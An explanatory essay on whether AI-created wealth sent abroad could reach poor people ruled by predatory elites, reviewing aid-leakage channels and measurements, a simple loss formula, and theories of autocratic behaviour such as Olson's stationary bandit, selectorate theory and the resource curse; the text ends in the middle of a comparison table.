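# Whether AI-generated wealth would reach people ruled by predatory elites

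## What would it take for AI wealth to reach someone under a predatory ruler?

People who plan for a world made rich by artificial intelligence (AI) often propose sharing the wealth with everyone alive. Rich democracies already have taxes and welfare states that could distribute it. But for someone whose rulers keep whatever they can seize, the wealth would mostly have to come from abroad and get past those rulers.

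Governments and relief agencies have sent money, food and medicine into places ruled by predatory elites for decades. The record of that aid bears on this question, and two terms recur in it. A predatory elite consists of rulers or armed groups who live by taking resources from the people they control and do not answer to them. An autocracy is a state where voters cannot remove their rulers through free and fair elections. The two overlap, but some autocrats build clinics and roads, and some armed groups rob villages inside democracies.

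### Cheap labour and the rents left over

The American journalist Matthew Yglesias argues in The Argument's *We may miss the sweatshops* (2026) that almost every country that has grown rich since Britain started with textiles. Sewing needs many workers and simple machines, and even a badly paid factory job beats subsistence farming. Countries then moved into more complicated industries, and each newcomer climbed faster than the last, as Korea did after Japan and China did after Korea. All of them depended on customers in rich countries who gained from cheap foreign labour. If robots can make socks for less, those customers will buy robot-made socks instead.

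Migration would suffer too. Its strongest defence in rich countries is that immigrants work, and the defence fails once employers no longer need workers.

That leaves natural resources. Economists call the income from controlling something scarce a rent, and Yglesias expects automation to make the struggle over rents more vicious. A mine run by machines needs very few local workers, but it still needs legal permission to dig. The internationally recognised government grants that permission, so it collects the rent and has no particular need to share it. A group that seized power in a coup would collect the rent instead, and Yglesias thinks endless rounds of violence could follow.

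The World Bank's *Poverty, Prosperity, and Planet Report* (2026) finds that nearly all poor households own a single productive asset, their own ability to work. A fall in wages would therefore cut the value of the only thing they have to sell, which makes his scenario more worrying.

Yglesias remains pessimistic despite raising objections to his own argument. Poor countries have domestic markets, and cheap AI tools might help them build industries to serve those markets without imported experts. AI could also make schooling and health care cheaper. One reader of the essay reasonably asked for evidence that a robot will ever sew more cheaply than a worker in a poor country. Yglesias treats full automation as a scenario to prepare for, not as a forecast.

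Another difficulty with the argument is that many of the poorest people live in countries that never got far up the ladder. According to the World Bank's *Education and urbanization alone may not end global extreme poverty* (2026), Sub-Saharan Africa made gains in schooling and urban growth comparable to South Asia's, yet poverty there fell very little. These associations do not establish causes, but they suggest that for some countries automation would remove a route out of poverty that was already working badly.

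Transfers from abroad are the obvious substitute for lost wages, but Yglesias sees little precedent for large, lasting ones and doubts that voters in rich countries would pay for them. Even if they did, the money would still have to reach the people living under a predatory ruler.

### How many people live under such rulers

The V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg scores the world's political regimes every year. Its *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counts 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025. Six billion people, or 74% of humanity, live in the autocracies. About 2.3 billion of them live in closed autocracies such as China and Afghanistan. The other 3.8 billion live in electoral autocracies such as India and Pakistan, which hold elections that fall short of democratic standards.

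Six billion is too high a figure for the people who live under predatory elites, because V-Dem classifies countries by elections, civil liberties and checks on the executive, not by whether their rulers steal. The number of autocracies is also uncertain. Nord and colleagues place 21 countries so close to the line between democracy and autocracy that measurement error could move them across it, so the count could be anywhere from 84 to 105. A single large country can also change the population totals substantially. Our World in Data, using the same classification, reports that the number of people with democratic rights fell from 3.9 billion in 2016 to 2.2 billion in 2025, and India's 1.4 billion people account for a large part of that drop.

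Extreme poverty is a narrower and more relevant category. The World Bank estimates that 811 million people, one in ten, live on less than $3.00 a day in 2026, measured in 2021 dollars and adjusted for price differences between countries. In its September update, the World Bank (2026) found rates below 5% in every region except Sub-Saharan Africa and a grouping that combines the Middle East and North Africa with Afghanistan and Pakistan.

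The World Bank's *Poverty & Inequality Update* (2025) estimates that 71% of the world's extremely poor live in Sub-Saharan Africa. Since 2022, most of the world's extremely poor have lived in states that the Bank classes as fragile or affected by conflict. The Bank expects a quarter of the world's extremely poor to live in Nigeria and the Democratic Republic of Congo by 2030.

In V-Dem's data, 66% of Sub-Saharan Africans live under autocracies. Poverty is not spread evenly across the region's regimes, so multiplying that figure by the 71% would not give the number of poor Africans under autocrats. V-Dem places Nigeria, which has a very large poor population, in its grey zone on the democratic side. Still, a plan to share AI wealth with the world's poorest people would have to work mainly in weak states and under rulers whom voters cannot easily remove.

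Official aid already goes to countries with predatory rulers. Autocracies received 79% of it in 2019, up from 64% in 2010, according to OECD figures cited by the Carnegie Endowment (2023). Most of that rise came from countries that became autocracies while donors continued to fund them. But a shrinking share of aid goes to where the poorest live. Sub-Saharan Africa received 24% in 2023, down from a peak of 38% in 2006, according to the OECD's *Reducing poverty and inequalities through official development assistance* (2025).

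### What outsiders could send

An outside payer has three broad options, and a thief faces a different task with each.

**Money to governments** enters the national budget, and the government is supposed to spend it on its people. This option is the simplest to administer and can in principle benefit a whole population. But under a predatory elite, the money goes directly to the people most likely to keep it.

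**Direct cash transfers** to individuals bypass the government's budget. The payer needs a list of recipients, a way to pay each of them, and shops where they can spend the money. Each gives someone local a chance to interfere.

**Free services** might include vaccination, or medical advice and teaching from an AI system over a phone. Nobody can steal a lesson the way they can steal cash. But a ruler can still block the service, charge for access to it, or close the public clinic that provides the same service.

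Proposals for sharing AI wealth differ in which of these they would send. The Windfall Clause, for instance, would have AI firms commit in advance to give away part of any extremely high profits, and that money could fund all three.

### Where the dollar can go missing

*Can Digital Aid Deliver During Humanitarian Crises?* (Callen, Fajardo-Steinhäuser and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with digital payments in Afghanistan. It lists four ways a hostile regime can capture aid along the delivery chain, the steps between payer and recipient.

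A regime can divert money by manipulating the list of recipients. Officials who influence eligibility can favour their supporters or add ghost beneficiaries, which are invented or ineligible names whose payments someone else collects. Every payment may then match the list and still go to the wrong people. Callen and colleagues cite research in several countries that found most diversion at national and regional level, through bureaucracies and parties.

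Most people picture theft as happening in transit. Armed men can seize food and banknotes from convoys or at borders, airports and distribution points. Digital payments leave fewer places where this can happen.

They also make the payment firm more important. A regime can demand bribes or extra taxes from the firm, or from the merchants who serve recipients, and it has legal authority over both. Callen and colleagues see a possible advantage, because economic theory suggests that one negotiated tax on one provider may cost less in total than many uncoordinated demands for money along a road. But the regime then has a single company to threaten, so the advantage depends on how well that company can bargain.

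Finally, officials or gunmen can wait until people have their money and then demand a share, which is known as post-delivery taxation. This takes more effort than emptying a warehouse, since the collectors must go from one poor household to the next, but whoever sends the money will miss it if they stop monitoring at delivery.

Two further losses belong beside these four, and neither requires anyone to touch the aid itself.

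The first is currency conversion. To take invented figures, suppose a dollar buys 125 units of local money on the street, but the central bank makes aid agencies exchange their dollars at 100. Recipients get 20% less than the dollars were worth, and the central bank gets hard currency at a discount. The agencies' accounts still balance, so the loss doesn't show up there.

The second is budget substitution, in which a government cuts its own spending on people because outsiders are providing for them. If a charity pays for a district's school meals and the ministry then cancels its own programme, the children may be no better fed than before, even if the charity's food reaches every one of them. The ministry keeps the money it would have spent.

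### How much is left

A simple formula puts these losses together:

**Net gain per dollar sent = (1 − a)(1 − x)(1 − d)(1 − p) − w**

Here *a* is the share spent on delivery, *x* the share lost in currency conversion, *d* the share diverted before delivery, and *p* the share someone takes from recipients afterwards. The last term, *w*, is the public spending the government withdraws for each dollar sent.

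The first four losses multiply because each takes a fraction of what the earlier ones left. The withdrawn spending is subtracted at the end because it comes from a separate budget. It can exceed everything that arrived, leaving people worse off than if nobody had sent anything.

The following example uses invented numbers, chosen only to show the arithmetic.

| Step | Loss | Left from $1.00 |
|---|---|---|
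| Delivery cost (*a*) | 10% | $0.90 |
| Currency conversion (*x*) | 20% | $0.72 |
| Diversion before delivery (*d*) | 10% | $0.65 |
| Post-delivery taxation (*p*) | 33% | $0.43 |
| Public spending withdrawn (*w*) | $0.10 | $0.33 |

About 33 cents of each dollar sent remain, so the payer has to send about three dollars to make someone one dollar better off. An auditor who looked only for theft before delivery would correctly report a 10% leakage rate (the share of a transfer lost to diversion, as a particular study measures it) but miss most of the loss. Ending that theft would raise the net gain only to 38 cents, while ending taxation after delivery would raise it to 55 cents.

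Of the five terms, delivery cost is the easiest to observe, because the payer has records of it. Callen and colleagues put it at 6.7 cents for each dollar delivered in their programme, against 17 cents for cash-based aid from the World Food Programme, the United Nations food agency. The formula measures cost as a share of each dollar sent, so those figures become roughly 6% and 15%. Withdrawn public spending is probably the hardest term to estimate, because it requires guessing what the government would have spent without the aid.

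The formula also treats each loss as fixed, but a ruler can adapt. If a payer stops theft in transit, the same officials may tax recipients instead, so that *p* rises as *d* falls. A study that measures only one term before and after a reform can therefore overstate what the reform achieved.

### Why coverage is a separate question

The formula describes what happens to a dollar once someone sends it to a particular person, so it leaves out people who are sent nothing. Coverage, the share of the intended people whom a programme reaches at all, can be very low even when theft is rare. For example, a scheme can deliver 95 cents of every dollar it sends and still reach only one in twenty of the people it is meant for.

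Leakage rates alone are not enough to determine which of two schemes is preferable. Suppose a country has a million intended recipients, and each scheme spends one dollar per person reached. The careful scheme reaches 50,000 people and leaves them $47,500 better off in total. The leaky scheme reaches 800,000 people and leaves each of them 33 cents better off, as in the example above, for a total of $264,000. However, it also costs sixteen times as much and may put a good deal of money in the ruler's hands.

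Improving one of the two measures often worsens the other. An agency that withdraws from the districts with the worst theft lowers its leakage rate, because the rate no longer counts the people it abandoned. Good results also tend to come from places where delivery was already feasible. The Afghan experiment covered 2,409 households in three cities, and it depended on mobile phones, merchants who accepted digital payments, well-stocked markets and the approval of the Taliban authorities. The World Bank estimates that nearly three-quarters of the world's extremely poor people live in rural areas, and many of them would lack at least one of those conditions.

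A foreign programme with low coverage can harm the people it misses. If the government cuts spending across a whole province because the programme serves part of it, those people lose public money and receive nothing in its place.

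## Why would a ruler take the money, or let it through?

Some rulers take almost everything their people have, while others leave them a good part of their income and even build schools. The main theories of why rulers differ are about money that people earn. Money from abroad changes a ruler's incentives, usually for the worse.

### Bandits who stay

*Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, a 1993 paper by the economist Mancur Olson, begins with a puzzle from 1920s China. Warlords taxed their territories heavily and kept much of the money for themselves. Yet most people under one of them, Feng Yu-hsiang, apparently preferred him to the roving bandits his army fought.

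A roving bandit has no reason to leave anything behind, and people who expect him produce little worth stealing. A stationary bandit robs the same people every year. He can collect more by taking only part of their income, keeping other thieves away, and paying for public goods, such as peace and roads, that raise the output he taxes.

Olson called this stake an "encompassing interest". A ruler who collects a third of any rise in national income gains from spending another dollar on public goods as long as it raises that income by more than three dollars. Such a ruler still takes as much as he can, but Olson thought "predatory state" was a misleading name even for autocracies, because the ruler is less like a wolf than like a rancher who waters his cattle.

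To see how far the ruler would raise the tax rate *t*, suppose people would produce 100 if nobody taxed them and work less as *t* rises, so that output is 100(1 − *t*). The ruler's revenue is then 100*t*(1 − *t*).

| Tax rate | Output | Ruler takes | People keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 25% | 75 | 18.75 | 56.25 |
| 50% | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 75% | 25 | 18.75 | 6.25 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

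A purely selfish ruler stops raising the tax rate when a higher rate would shrink output so much that he collects less. That point might be 50%, depending on how strongly people respond to tax. In *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule*, McGuire and Olson (1996) proved that a self-interested majority whose members earn income in the market redistributes less to itself than an autocrat would take, because the majority loses earnings as well as tax revenue when output falls.

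The ruler also has to expect to stay in power. Olson argued that if a ruler fears he will soon lose power, he gains by seizing any asset that is worth more now than the tax it would bring him in his remaining time. Take a cow that sells for $200 and brings in $20 of tax a year. Ignoring interest, a ruler who expects to last less than ten years does better by taking the cow. People have little reason to trust his promises to leave it alone, because an autocracy has no court that can overrule him. An armed group that may lose its territory next month has even less reason for restraint.

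The economist Tyler Cowen objects in Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006) that rulers such as Stalin and Mao did not behave like profit-maximisers. Olson thought that most of the harm autocrats do to society came from their appetite for military power, prestige and territory, but a ruler who wanted those things would still want as much revenue as possible. Famines that kill taxpayers are harder to explain by a desire for revenue. A ruler who allows such famines might also turn away aid that would have made him richer.

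### Money nobody had to earn

Now suppose foreigners send the same people another 20 a year. The money arrives no matter how hard they work, so the ruler can take it without reducing what they produce. If he can tax it separately, his only selfish reason to tax it at less than 100% is the cost of collection.

If the ruler can't tell aid from wages, he has to tax both at the same rate, and people can still end up with less money. Before the aid, he took 25 and left people with 25. With the aid, his revenue becomes *t*[100(1 − *t*) + 20], which peaks at a tax rate of 60%. People now earn 40 and receive 20, he takes 36 of that 60, and they keep 24. The ruler has gained 11 and the people have lost 1, though they also work less, which is worth something to them. These numbers depend on an invented output curve and a ruler who can change tax rates freely, so they illustrate the danger but don't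 measure it.

In Olson's model, a ruler has more reason to let aid through if it makes people more productive. A ruler who takes half of all output gains 50 cents whenever a healthier workforce produces another dollar, so he benefits from admitting vaccines. But he also has a reason to stop buying his own. Once foreigners run enough clinics, another clinic adds too little output to repay him for funding it, and he can cut the health budget. The earlier formula subtracts this budget substitution as *w*.

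### Paying the people who keep a ruler in power

Olson's ruler needs nobody's support, but real rulers depend on generals, police chiefs and party officials. *The Logic of Political Survival* (Bueno de Mesquita, Smith and colleagues, 2003) examines why leaders who preside over corruption and misery often outlast those who bring peace and prosperity.

Selectorate theory explains the ruler's choice in terms of two groups. The selectorate is everyone with a real say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition is the part of the selectorate whose support the leader needs to stay in power. The coalition might be half the voters in a democracy, or a few generals in a military dictatorship.

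A leader can reward supporters with private goods, such as cash or permission to take bribes, or with public goods that benefit everyone. Suppose he has $10 million to spend. If he divides it among 100 supporters, each gets $100,000, which is more than a water system would be worth to them. With five million supporters, each would get only $2, and clean water is probably the better way to keep their support.

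*Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith 2008) explains why small coalitions can also be cheap to keep loyal. A challenger who takes power may drop the people who helped him. If 100,000 people are eligible for 100 places, each has one chance in a thousand of a lasting place under the new leader. The current leader's supporters therefore accept less than he could afford to pay, and he keeps the difference.

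In their model, oil income and foreign aid are both "free resources" that reach a government without any work by its citizens. A leader with a small coalition keeps a large share of this money and spends most of the rest on his supporters. Ordinary people then have more to gain from a revolution, so he restricts whatever helps them organise, such as a free press and public meetings.

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith tested this with an index that combined civil liberties, radio ownership, large strikes and published tax data for most countries from 1972 to 1994. Where unrest was rising and the coalition was small, more oil or aid relative to the economy was associated with a lower score five years later. But oil was also associated with lower scores where unrest was falling, where they had predicted no change, so something other than fear of revolution may explain part of the pattern.

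Clarke and Stone (2008) also criticized the original book's statistics. In *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, they argued that its method causes omitted variable bias, so it may attribute to coalition size the effects of other features of democracy. In a newer test, *Political Life Cycles*, Melnick, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita (2023) found that public goods and freedoms decline the longer a leader has ruled, though coalition size matters more. This is some evidence against Olson's case for long reigns, but it isn't a direct test, because the study looked at years already served and Olson's argument concerns the years a ruler expects to have left.

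If selectorate theory is right, even a direct cash transfer can be useful to the ruler. He can reward a police chief by letting him tax the recipients, at no cost to the treasury.

### If machines replace taxpayers

Countries rich in oil or minerals tend to have slower growth and more poverty than countries with varied economies, a pattern economists call the resource curse. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) explains it through incentives. A government that relies on taxing people's work earns more when it builds schools and courts. Educating people brings little money to a government that relies on oil, because it only has to get the oil out of the ground and to a port.

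Drago and Laine expect AI to have the same effect on a larger scale. If machines do nearly all the work, governments will collect their revenue from AI companies and the firms that use AI, and spending on people will no longer pay for itself. Oil states still need some workers, and they have a reason to develop other industries because the oil will run out. Neither restraint applies to AI, which could also replace soldiers and officials.

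The ruler of a poor country may have no AI companies to tax, but mines operated by machines, as in Yglesias's scenario, and aid that replaces lost wages would give him similar incentives. In the tax example, the single tax rate that brings the ruler the most money reaches 100% once aid equals what people could earn if they weren't taxed. Automation lowers those earnings, so the rate reaches 100% with less aid.

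Rich countries already support many people who produce little, which suggests that the curse is avoidable. In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) note that nearly every developed country makes large transfers to the old, the disabled and the destitute. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI and robots that could do essentially all human work.) They explain that such an arrangement can sustain itself because taxpayers fund a legal system that punishes tax evasion. Each rich citizen keeps paying because the others would enforce the law against him. Trammell and Ho also understand why people might want a stronger guarantee.

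In Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, the writer Scott Alexander is fairly hopeful about democracies. He thinks it quite likely that governments will keep control of AI and that voters will then tax its owners.

Both replies rely on institutions that people under a predatory elite lack. Pensioners in a democracy vote, and most other voters have elderly parents or expect to grow old. A ruler with a small coalition and no elections could give the money to a general instead, so he needs some other reason to pay a pension to someone outside the coalition.

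### Why Gulf rulers share

The Gulf monarchies suggest that rulers can have a reason to let money reach their people. Voters cannot remove these rulers, and much of their revenue has come from oil, yet they provide generous services to citizens. Eibl and Hertog (2023), in *From Rents to Welfare*, argue that the rulers do this out of fear.

Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person, a little over $8,000 between 1995 and 2014. Oman's child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality was still 109 per thousand that year.

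Oman's rulers did not become generous just because they had oil. In 1968 Sultan Said budgeted 75% of spending for defence, 1.3% for health and 0.8% for education. "This is why you lost India, you educated the people," he told British diplomats. But a rebellion in the southern region of Dhofar had grown into a Marxist movement seeking to take over the whole country, and another group was organising young people elsewhere.

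In 1970 Qaboos deposed his father, the sultan of Oman, with British backing. The number of schools rose from 3 that year to 68 in 1973, and the number of clinics from 13 to 29. Military spending rose too, because oil revenue could pay for both.

Eibl and Hertog then looked at oil-rich countries worldwide where an organised mass movement had threatened to take over the central government. They compared each with a statistical estimate of how it would have developed without the threat. Over the next 15 years, secondary school enrolment was 15 percentage points higher than estimated. They found no consistent improvement where the movement was separatist or the country lacked oil. They call the ruler's strategy mass co-optation, which means using welfare to win over people who might otherwise support the rebels.

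The enrolment estimate rests on only nine countries that faced such a threat. The wider effect held for left-wing movements, which usually demand redistribution, but not for others. It also disappeared when Eibl and Hertog replaced oil income with aid or mineral income. Those incomes were much smaller, which makes an effect harder to detect, but it would be unwise to assume that aid makes a threatened ruler generous, as oil sometimes did.

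These findings seem to contradict Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, who expect rulers with oil to answer unrest by cutting public goods. But they measured freedoms that help people organise, whereas Eibl and Hertog measured schooling and health. A ruler can open clinics and ban meetings at the same time. Eibl and Hertog found that physical repression increased after every type of threat.

### Fear of revolt when machines do the policing

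Fear of revolt was a weak restraint on rulers even before AI. Olson pointed out that people do not overthrow a ruler merely because they would all be better off without him. Each rebel bears the full risk of rebelling but gets only a tiny share of the benefit, so most people don't rebel. Oman's rulers changed course only when organised rebels seemed to have a real chance of winning.

Drago and Laine doubt that fear of revolt would restrain an autocrat with advanced AI, because he could detect nearly every serious threat to his power and use cheap autonomous drones to defeat an armed uprising. They also argue that a ruler who has bought off the public can return to repression later. Eibl and Hertog expect welfare systems to be more durable, because cutting them gives the opposition a cause to organize around. But that protection would also be lost if the ruler could easily suppress the protests.

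Repression sometimes fails today because soldiers and police change sides. An automated force would need fewer people, but some would still have to command, repair and supply it, and they could demand rewards for their loyalty. They would be a very small winning coalition, which is bad for everyone outside it. This is a forecast, and it fits a well-organised state better than a militia or a government that barely controls its own countryside.

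A ruler who still fears revolt might welcome a large cash programme that somebody else pays for. Cordella and Onder (2020), in *Sharing Oil Rents and Political Violence*, find that a government can head off violence by sharing much of its oil wealth, but may provoke it by sharing only a little. They also find that direct payments to people prevent violence best.

### When transfers get through

| Theory | The ruler lets transfers through when | The ruler takes them when |
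|---|---|---|
| Stationary bandit | They raise output that he can tax, and he expects a long rule | They arrive whether or not people work, or he expects to fall soon |
| Selectorate theory | He needs the support of a large part of the population | A few supporters keep him in power |
| Resource curse and intelligence curse | He still earns most of his revenue from people's work | Oil, minerals or machines provide his revenue |
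| Mass co-optation | An organised movement could seize the central government, and welfare would weaken it | Threats are weak, separatist or easy to suppress |

All four theories predict that a ruler with few supporters, no elections and little fear of revolt would take cash rather than let it through. They predict that vaccines are more likely to reach people, because vaccines make poor private rewards and help to keep taxpayers and soldiers healthy. The outcome for an AI tutor is harder to predict, because it could raise output but also help people organise.

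A payer can give the ruler another reason for restraint by threatening to stop the payments. Suppose a programme sends 20 a year and will end for good if the ruler takes more than a tenth. He can seize 20 once or collect 2 every year, so, ignoring interest, he gains more from restraint if he expects to rule for more than ten years. The threat works only if he believes the payer would abandon people who depend on the money. He may well doubt it, since the payer probably cares more about those people than he does.

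## How much aid goes missing, and how is that measured?

A threat to stop payments if a ruler takes more than a tenth works only if the payer can find out how much he took. People who steal aid don't report it, and polls about corruption mostly measure opinion. Economists therefore compare two separate records of the same money or goods, one from before anyone could have stolen them and one from after, and count the gap as the loss. Their estimates of the loss range from a few percent to almost 90%, depending on where in the delivery chain they look.

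### Deposits in offshore banks

Andersen, Johannesen and Rijkers (2022), in *Elite Capture of Foreign Aid*, looked for stolen aid in foreign bank accounts. They used World Bank records to find the dates and amounts of its payments to each country. They then used data that the Bank for International Settlements collects from banks worldwide to see how much each country's residents held in 45 financial centres. They classed 17 of these centres, including Switzerland and the Cayman Islands, as havens that offer secrecy, and used the other 28, such as Germany and France, as a comparison.

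The main sample was the 22 countries where World Bank payments averaged at least 2% of GDP a year between 1990 and 2010. Most are in Africa, but the sample also includes Afghanistan.

The regression tests whether a country's haven deposits grew faster than usual in the quarters when it received more aid than usual. It compares each country only with itself, so it doesn't matter that Ghanaians always hold more money abroad than Burundians. It also allows for the country's economic growth and for anything that affected all countries in the same quarter.

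An aid payment worth 1% of GDP came with a 3.4% rise in haven deposits that quarter. Deposits in the other centres fell by 1.5%, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. The other centres serve as a placebo test, because if a crisis had both attracted aid and driven money out of the country, some of that money should have gone to Frankfurt or London. Haven deposits also showed no unusual growth in the year before a payment, and they didn't fall back in the year after.

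In their 2020 draft, Andersen and colleagues convert a 3.4% rise in haven deposits into a leakage rate. These deposits averaged 2.2% of GDP, so the rise equals about 0.075% of GDP. Dividing that by an aid payment of 1% of GDP gives a leakage of 7.5 cents per dollar. The 95% confidence interval is 2.5 to 12.5 cents, and the estimate falls to 5 cents when countries are weighted by the aid they received.

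The rate was higher in countries that depended more on aid:

| World Bank aid per year | Countries | Estimated leakage to havens |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1% of GDP | 46 | About 4%, not distinguishable from zero |
| At least 2% of GDP | 22 | 7.5% |
| At least 3% of GDP | 7 | About 15% |

That is a bad sign for any plan to send poor countries sums large relative to their economies. But the countries that receive the most aid are also among the worst governed, so poor governance, rather than the amount of aid, may be why a larger share goes missing there.

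The bank data do not show who owned the deposits, so the money could include, for example, fees that local contractors sent abroad. Andersen and colleagues doubt that contractors explain the increase, because haven deposits rose less where local firms won more of the contracts. They think theft by ruling elites fits the evidence better. An early draft concluded that aid payments "cause" the deposits, according to Rappler. The version that the World Bank published used the words "coincide with" instead.

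### What the offshore figure leaves out

Data on haven deposits don't capture stolen aid that is spent at home, whether by a minister who buys a villa in the capital, a district official who keeps a school's money, or supporters whom a ruler pays off. The data also miss anyone who uses a shell company. If a Tanzanian owns a Panamanian company that holds a Swiss account, the statistics assign the deposit to Panama.

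For these reasons, Andersen and colleagues call their estimate a lower bound. But it could be too high if World Bank payments tend to arrive alongside money from other donors, because elites may then be stealing from a larger total than the calculation includes.

The method also cannot distinguish theft of aid from theft of other public money that the aid freed up. The second kind of theft belongs under withdrawn public spending (*w*) in the earlier formula, not diversion (*d*).

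In *Crypto Capture of Foreign Aid*, Agarwal, Jin and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to cryptocurrency, using data on $238 billion of World Bank aid to 93 countries between 2018 and 2024. They found that Bitcoin activity jumped in the month when a payment arrived, mainly in anonymous and newly created wallets. They estimate that 2 to 6 cents of each dollar leaked, or $1.7 billion to $4.4 billion across the payments whose arrival they studied.

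This evidence is weaker than the bank data. In their 2025 draft, Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot identify individuals or link a surge precisely to one country. In a discussion of the paper, Gloria Yang Yu of Singapore Management University questions what the jump measures, because users can disguise their location and traders can inflate volumes by trading with themselves. Yu also asks whether cryptocurrency replaces offshore banking or supplements it. If elites use both, the two leakage rates might need to be added together.

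### Following a grant to the school

*Local Capture* (Reinikka and Svensson, 2004) traced a Ugandan school grant most of the way along its route. In the early 1990s, the central government paid the grant for every primary school pupil to cover books, chalk and other non-wage costs. The money went to district offices, which were supposed to pass it on to schools. This was a government programme, but foreign aid that enters a national budget can take the same route.

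In 1996 survey teams visited 250 schools and worked out what each had received between 1991 and 1995, valuing textbooks and stationery at market prices. On average, schools had received 13% of the grant. In the yearly data, 73% of schools got less than 5% of what the government had sent for them. The average rose over the period but was still only 22% in 1995.

Reinikka and Svensson thought it unlikely that head teachers had kept income and hidden it from the survey teams, because parents paid most of the schools' costs and demanded proper accounts. Treasury and district records showed that the money had reached the districts, so the loss happened between the district office and the school.

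Tracking is good at finding where in the chain money disappears, but less good at finding who ends up with it. The district offices had no reliable records of what they had paid each school. Local accounts suggested that much of the money went into politics, including higher allowances for councillors, and little of that money would have reached a Swiss bank. On the day the money arrived, officials would meet local politicians and well-connected citizens to decide how to use it.

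The grant was also unusually easy to divert because few parents knew it existed. Teachers knew what their salaries should be and would have complained if the money had stopped. Even so, a payroll check found that 20% of teachers' salaries in 1993 had gone to ghost teachers. The 87% loss applies only to the grants, which made up 23% of government spending on primary education, and not to Uganda's whole school budget.

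### How much did the newspapers do?

The Ugandan government responded by publishing its monthly transfers to each district in national newspapers. *Fighting Corruption to Improve Schooling* (Reinikka and Svensson, 2005) reports that the average school received 24% of its grant in 1995 and 82% in 2001. The median school's share rose from zero to 82%.

The newspapers' part in this was estimated by comparing schools at different distances from a place that sold them. Head teachers closer to one knew more about the size and timing of the grant, and their schools' share rose more.

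The campaign became a famous example of how cheaply a government could reduce corruption. But Hubbard's *Putting the Power of Transparency in Context* (2007) argues that its admirers credited the newspapers with the combined effects of several reforms. The government abolished school fees in 1997, which almost doubled enrolment and made parents aware that the state was now paying. It also replaced the lump sum it sent each district with separate grants paid into separate bank accounts. Donors demanded better monitoring, and the education ministry audited the flow of funds.

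In 2001, schools with access to newspapers received about 9 percentage points more of their entitlement than schools without. Their improvement since 1995 was also about 14 points larger, while the overall improvement was 58 points. Newspapers may have caused more than a quarter of the change, because officials who feared exposure may have started paying remote schools too, and a comparison between schools would miss that effect.

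Reinikka and Svensson once tried to include such effects and estimated that the campaign explained nearly 75% of the improvement. They later dropped the figure, and Svensson told Hubbard that they had become less comfortable with the assumptions behind it.

A replication, *Information Reduces Corruption and Improves Enrolment (But Not Schooling)*, rebuilt the data and confirmed that the newspaper campaign reduced theft. The result held after the replicators controlled for signs that some communities were better able than others to demand their money once fees ended. They could not confirm the original claim that pupils learned more. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how much the newspapers helped.

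Hubbard also calculated the loss in shillings rather than as a percentage. The total grant grew from about 8 billion shillings in 1995 to 38.9 billion in 2001, and the amount reaching schools rose from less than 2 billion to almost 32 billion. Officials diverted about 6 billion shillings in 1995 and 7 billion in 2001, a fall of only 12% after inflation. A funder who cares only about the pupils would consider this a great success, but one who mainly wants to avoid financing corrupt officials would see little progress.

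### Comparing rice sent with rice received

After Indonesia's economy collapsed in 1997–98, the government let poor households buy 20 kg of rice a month at about 60% below the market price. The full subsidy was worth about 9% of the median eligible household's spending. Village heads divided the rice, and the central government hardly checked who got it as long as the villages sent in the payments.

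Olken (2005), in *Corruption and the Costs of Redistribution*, compared warehouse records for 100 villages with a survey of 120 households in each. The survey asked whether a household had received rice but not how much, so he assumed that every recipient had received the full 20 kg. On that assumption, 17.8% of the rice was missing, and the share would be higher if some recipients got less.

The real loss may have been much higher. If recipients got 15 kg each, the missing share rises to 28%. Another survey found that only 19% of recipients got the full 20 kg and 68% got less than 10 kg.

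About 60% of the missing rice came from a tenth of the villages. If the gap existed because households had forgotten about the rice or didn't want to admit to receiving it, a little would have been missing almost everywhere. During his fieldwork, Olken visited a village where residents said deliveries had stopped completely, although the warehouse had recorded 1.6 tons going there every month.

When Olken combined the same villages into districts, the missing share of rice fell from 17.8% to 8.7%. Some villages had divided their rice into small portions for many households. Olken counted each portion as a full 20 kg, so these villages had an apparent surplus, which offset the theft in neighbouring villages in the district totals. A national survey with only district-level data gave a similar figure of 9.3%. An auditor with only district-level data could therefore report about half the loss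 that village records would show.

His method is cheap because many countries already run household surveys. It cannot detect losses that occur before the rice leaves the warehouse, such as inflated purchase prices, or anything officials demand from households afterwards.

### Did theft cancel the benefit?

Olken then asked whether Indonesians would have been better off without the programme. Taxes discourage work and trade, so raising a dollar costs an economy more than a dollar. He weighed that cost against the benefit of moving resources to poorer people. In one version of the calculation, an extra dollar is worth ten times as much to a person with a tenth of the income. He assumed the missing rice went to the richest surveyed household in each district, where it would do little good.

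In that version, the programme was worth having only if raising a dollar cost the economy less than $1.12, compared with $1.35 if there had been no theft. Theft therefore changed whether the programme was worth having only if the true cost was between those figures. When Olken gave more weight to the poor, the programme was worth having at any cost up to $1.42, even with theft.

He concluded that, on reasonable assumptions, theft was enough to turn a beneficial programme into a harmful one. That conclusion depends heavily on the cost of raising a dollar, which nobody knows well. The estimates he cites run from $1.04 or $1.05 in Indonesia and Bangladesh to as much as $2.15 in India. At the Indonesian figure, the programme is still beneficial despite the theft.

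Theft accounted for about a fifth of the gap between the good the programme did and the good it could have done. The rest came from rice going to the wrong households.

The test is probably too strict for money from abroad. Olken assumed that Indonesian taxpayers would otherwise have kept the money, whereas foreign money would come from rich people, to whom it matters much less. But he counted stolen rice only as waste, which leaves out the further harm theft does if it helps a predatory elite stay in power.

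### Why the published rates differ so much

| Study | Records compared | Share missing | Main blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andersen and colleagues | World Bank payments and haven deposits | 7.5% | Money kept or spent at home, shell companies |
| Agarwal and colleagues | World Bank payments and Bitcoin activity | 2–6% | Money that never becomes cryptocurrency |
| Reinikka and Svensson | Central government grants and school records | 87% in 1991–95 | Who ended up with the money |
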